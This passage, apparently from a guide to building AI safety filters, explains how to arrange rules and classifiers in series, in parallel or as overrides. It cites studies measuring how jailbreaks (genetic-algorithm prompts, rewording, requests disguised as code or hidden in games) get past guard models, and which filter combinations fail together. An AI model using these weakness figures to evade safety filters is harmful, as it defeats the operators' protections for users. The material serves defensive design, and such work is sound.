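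*CTI-REALM* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that write detection rules, notes that earlier systems concentrated on writing or evaluating individual rules, not on the whole job. Language models could help with other parts of the job. Checking all 19,900 pairs in a 200-rule list for conflicts would be tedious for a person, but a model could do it for $199 at one cent per comparison. A model could also look for exceptions that are no longer needed. But if the bank's privacy rule conflicts with its rule on helping carers, somebody with authority still has to decide which one takes precedence.

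Di Filippo and colleagues also asked who would be responsible if an expert approved a machine-written rule that later missed an attack. Most participants said the human reviewer would be. Reviewing rules properly takes time, though. Slater's system wrote about 240 in each run, and a person who spent ten minutes on each would need 40 hours.

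## Using rules and classifiers together

An operator can use written rules and trained classifiers in the same filter. The way the operator connects them affects how much fixing one improves the whole filter.

### Four arrangements

When the components run in series, one that uses little compute screens everything and passes suspicious content to a slower, more thorough one. OpenAI does this for biology and self-harm. Small, fast classifiers pick out content on the subject, and Safety Reasoner, its policy-reading model, sorts that content into detailed categories to determine how the system should respond. OpenAI sets the small classifiers to catch nearly all relevant content, even if they also flag a lot that is harmless. A false alarm at this stage only leads to a second check. Cunningham and colleagues give the same reason for setting the first stage of Anthropic's two-stage classifier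 loosely, so that it passed on about 10% of traffic.

In a parallel setup, several components check the same content, and any of them can block it. The bank could run its text patterns alongside a trained classifier and block a reply if either flags it.

In an override, a fixed rule replaces a model's verdict. Temporal's *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides* (2026), a recipe from a workflow software company, uses a Claude model to label each text "safe", "review" or "block". A program then looks for email addresses, phone numbers and banned words, and changes the label to "block" if it finds any. In the recipe's example, the model passes a friendly product review that includes an email address, and the rule blocks it. The program keeps the model's reasoning in the record, so staff can see it alongside the rule's result. Staff can also add rules without changing the model's instructions,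 and text written to persuade the model has no effect on the pattern matching.

Temporal's rules can only make a verdict stricter, so they block the same texts as a parallel arrangement would. An override that allows content is much riskier. If the bank's "helpline" exception were an override of this kind, it would let attackers past every component, not just the rule against number words.

Rules and classifiers can be used one after the other, with a quick rule blocking a new attack until a retrained classifier is ready. The bank could deploy its rule against eight number words, train the classifier on spelled-out card numbers, and then delete the rule. Customers who want the helpline number in words would face false alarms only until then. In the earlier example of repair times, the rule would be in use for just under three days. It would be more useful if retraining took weeks.

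Before deleting the rule, the bank should test the classifier without it. The rule also needs an expiry date, or it may stay in place after it is no longer needed, as exceptions often do.

### Repairs in series

Let s be the share of attacks that the screen passes on, and r the share of those that the policy-reading model blocks. If an attack has to be caught by both, the filter catches

s × r

of all attacks. Suppose s is 95% and r is 70%, so the filter catches about 67%. Then a new attack appears, and the screen recognises only 40% of it.

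| Repair | Screen passes on | Policy reader blocks | Caught overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 70% | 28% |
| Edit the policy | 40% | 99% | about 40% |
| Retrain the screen | 95% | 70% | about 67% |
| Both | 95% | 99% | about 94% |

After the policy is edited, the filter still misses 60% of the attacks because the policy reader never receives them. An operator who tested the new policy by feeding the attacks directly to the policy reader would see a 99% success rate and might think the problem was solved. The operator needs to test the whole filter and record what each component did, not just an overall score. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, for example, cites the 84% that OpenAI reported for that product's misuse monitor on one test set, but that figure alone doesn't show which component to repair.

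*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports a severe case of this problem. The filter it describes runs text patterns first, then a low-compute classifier based on word frequencies, and finally a larger model. The word-frequency classifier handled 80% of prompts from familiar sources by itself, with little loss of accuracy. But it classified 72% of attacks from unfamiliar sources as harmless with high confidence, so those never reached the larger model. The researchers warn that adjusting thresholds isn't enough, because the classifier is confident even about the attacks it misses. It gives almost no weight to words absent from its training data.

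Screening requests first mainly saves money. *CT0* (2026) tested a classifier that takes about 8 milliseconds per request and passes a request to a slower judge only when the classifier's score is between 0.3 and 0.7. Together they caught 94.4% of disguised harmful requests, and the judge ran on about a third of the inputs. The judge alone caught 96.7% of a smaller sample at a similar false positive rate.

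Running the two components in series also reduces false alarms if the filter blocks an exchange only when both flag it. If the screen flags 10% of harmless exchanges and the policy reader wrongly flags 1% of those, the filter blocks 0.1% of harmless exchanges.

### Misses and false alarms in parallel

When components run in parallel, an attack succeeds only if all of them miss it. If two components each miss 20% of attacks and their errors are independent, both miss only 4%. The combined false-alarm rate is nearly the sum of the components' individual rates, as it is with separate prompt and reply checks.

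The 4% figure is usually too optimistic, because components tend to miss some of the same attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two components that check the same input. If they miss shares p₁ and p₂, both miss

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With two components that each miss 20%, the combined miss rate is 4% when ρ is 0, 12% when ρ is 0.5, and 20% when ρ is 1. In the last case, adding the second component achieves nothing except more false alarms.

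Misses can be correlated even if neither component influences the other. Suppose 90% of attacks are plain and each component misses 10% of them, while the other 10% use a disguise that each component misses 90% of the time. Each component then misses 18% of attacks overall. Multiplying 18% by 18% suggests that about 3% get past both, but the true figure is 9%:

0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.09.

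Nearly all of the attacks that get through use the disguise. Attackers will notice what works, and once they all use it, 81% of attacks will succeed, even if the operator changes nothing.

### Jailbreaks against whole systems

In December 2025, Xin and colleagues published a test of jailbreaks against models guarded by filters. They collected 417 harmful requests in ten categories and paired each with a harmless request on the same topic. They used ten kinds of attack, seven models and six filters, including Llama Guard, OpenAI's moderation service and the general reasoning model o3. They tested one filter at a time, and each checked both prompts and replies except GradSafe, which checks only prompts.

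o3 did best against the attacks, letting less than 10% of any of them past both checks. Another filter, PromptGuard, also stopped nearly everything, but it flagged every one of the harmless requests too. This weakens the study's headline finding that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack, since a filter that blocks everything will always qualify. o3's results still support it, although o3 flagged 14% of the harmless requests, compared with 6% for Llama Guard.

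The results also show whether a prompt check and an output check fail independently. If they do, the share of prompts missed multiplied by the share of replies missed should roughly equal the share that got past both checks. The table compares these two figures for Llama Guard guarding Mistral 7B.

| Attack | Expected if independent | Actually passed both |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts evolved by a genetic algorithm | 6% | 13% |
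| Rewording by another model | 3% | 9% |
| Branching search over rewordings | 4% | 8% |
| Request disguised as program code | 15% | 20% |

In every row, more attempts passed than we would expect if the checks were independent, and in the first three rows at least about twice as many did. This is unsurprising when the same classifier does both checks. Some of the attempts that passed had produced refusals rather than successful jailbreaks, which matters mainly for the code attacks.

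Xin and colleagues didn't run different filters together, so their results don't show how many attacks a combination would catch. Llama Guard and o3, run in parallel, would flag between 14% and 20% of the study's harmless requests, depending on how much their errors overlap. Most of the attacks weren't designed to evade filters, so someone trying to get past a particular combination would probably succeed more often.

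Running the filters in series, with o3 checking only the exchanges that a first screen flags, would save time and money. o3 took about 250 times as long as Llama Guard and cost about one cent per check. Checking a million exchanges with o3 would cost $9,600. If a screen flagged 10% of them, checking only those would cost $960 plus the cost of the screen.

### Whether different filters miss the same attacks

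Filters that work in different ways can have very different weaknesses. In the same study, GradSafe, which examines how a language model's parameters react to a prompt, caught 89% of prompts from the branching search but none of those disguised as code. InjecGuard, a classifier trained to detect prompt injections, caught 27% of the branching-search prompts and all of those disguised as code. An operator who blocked every prompt that either filter flagged would have caught at least 89% of each type.

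In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tested combinations of Prompt Guard 2 (a very small trained classifier), WildGuard (a larger one), and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b (which reads a written policy). The table shows how many of 100 harmful goals attackers achieved against Vicuna, an older model with weak safeguards, when these filters checked the prompts. Attackers had 15 to 80 tries at each goal, depending on the attack, and needed only one success.

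| Filter on prompts | Optimised text added to the request | Request hidden in a quiz or game | Request rewritten by another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 100 | 91 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 60 | 57 | 94 |
| WildGuard | 3 | 23 | 60 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 18 | 26 | 62 |
| Both trained classifiers | 3 | 9 | 43 |
| All three | 0 | 6 | 16 |

The policy-reading model was no better than WildGuard at stopping any of these attacks, but adding it to the two trained classifiers cut the rewriting attack's successes from 43 to 16, so it evidently caught many prompts that they missed. By itself, Prompt Guard 2 seemed useless against rewriting, but adding it to WildGuard reduced the successes from 60 to 43. It probably blocked some versions of each request but let through others that worked, and WildGuard caught many of those. A component that appears useless when tested alone can therefore still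 improve a combined filter.

The position of a filter also matters. When WildGuard checked the prompt together with the reply, instead of the prompt alone, successful attacks using rewritten requests fell from 60 to 38, but those using requests hidden in a quiz or game rose from 23 to 65. Running Llama Guard 3 alongside it reduced successes with rewritten requests from 38 to 11, but successes with hidden requests only from 65 to 56.

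Adding components blocked more attacks but also more harmless prompts. With the newer gemini-3.1-flash-lite, the rewriting attack succeeded on 57% of goals against the two trained classifiers on prompts. Four checks, two on prompts and two on whole exchanges, reduced this to 6%, but refusals of harmless prompts that look harmful rose from 1.2% to 7.2%.

Majhi and colleagues also found that different kinds of classifier make different mistakes. On familiar attacks, the errors of a word-frequency classifier and a small neural model overlapped by only 23%. When the researchers altered characters in the text, a classifier that needs little compute scored more than 26 F1 points higher than a much larger language model.

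Alotaibi and Ahmed's results are less encouraging, partly because their attackers knew the defences and adapted to them. The researchers surrounded Vicuna with seven safeguards, including a guard model, two probes and a filter for unlikely text. The guard model stopped nearly everything in this test. Without it, attackers succeeded on 57% of harmful requests. The best of the other six safeguards let through 65% by itself, so the remaining five added little. When the researchers attacked each of the six separately, 47% of requests got past all of them, so the separate tests underestimated how often attackers would beat the combination.

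No pair of safeguards failed together noticeably more often than two runs of the same attack both succeeded on the unprotected model. Most of the overlap came from the guarded model answering some requests more readily than others, whatever the safeguard. Two components with quite different designs may therefore still fail on the same requests.

Running the safeguards together also caused more false alarms than their separate results suggested. Of 100 harmless prompts, 60 went unanswered with at least one of the seven safeguards when each ran alone, but 83 went unanswered when all seven ran together. Some safeguards change the prompt or the way the model generates its reply, and in combination these changes can cause refusals that no safeguard causes alone. Text patterns and classifiers that only check text and block it don't have this problem, but a rule that rewrites text might.

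The guard model's success also depended on the attack. It let through 3% of attacks from a genetic algorithm and 19% from a language model that rewrote its own prompts, even though the language model made far fewer attempts. An operator who had seen only the 3% result might have removed all the other defenses.

### Which component to repair first

Which component to repair first depends on how the two are arranged and what has changed. In series, if s is the screen's catch rate and r is the policy reader's, raising s by one percentage point adds r points to the filter's total, and raising r by one point adds s. When a new attack has cut s to 40% and r is 70%, each point gained by the screen adds 0.7 points overall, and each point gained by the policy reader adds only 0.4. If both repairs take similar effort, the operator should start with the component that catches less.

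The arrangement also determines how many components need a repair when the policy changes:

| Change | In series, where both must object | In parallel, where either can block |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid something new | Both components must catch it | One component is enough |
| Allow something new | One component is enough | Both components must let it through |

The policy already covers a new phrasing of a forbidden request. If the components run in series, the operator should first check whether the screen sent the attack to the policy reader, and retrain the screen if it didn't. Until the new version is ready, a crude rule can send matching content to the policy reader instead of blocking it. The bank's rule against eight number words would work much better this way, because the policy reader could recognise a helpline number and let it through. The rule's false alarms would then use compute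 and add some delay, but usually wouldn't block the customer's answer. If the components run in parallel, the operator can repair whichever one can catch the new phrasing with the fewest false alarms, since only one needs to catch it.

To forbid a new topic, the operator should edit the written policy first, because the edit can state the change directly. That may be enough if the filters run in parallel, but if they run in series, the screen must also pass the topic on. If a screen selects only biology and self-harm, a new clause about gambling will have no effect until a rule or a retrained classifier sends gambling content to the policy reader. A parallel arrangement is harder to update than a series one when the operator wants to allow something. The bank's new exception for its own savings bond would have no effect if a trained classifier alongside the policy reader kept blocking every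 investment recommendation.

For a disguised output, the operator should first check what each component receives. If the screen reads only the reply, a well-disguised one will never reach the policy reader, so editing the policy can't help. The operator should give the screen the prompt as well, as Anthropic did with its exchange check, and make sure the policy reader also gets both. A separate prompt check may be worth keeping in parallel, since WildGuard caught far more of the requests hidden in quizzes and games when it read the prompt alone.
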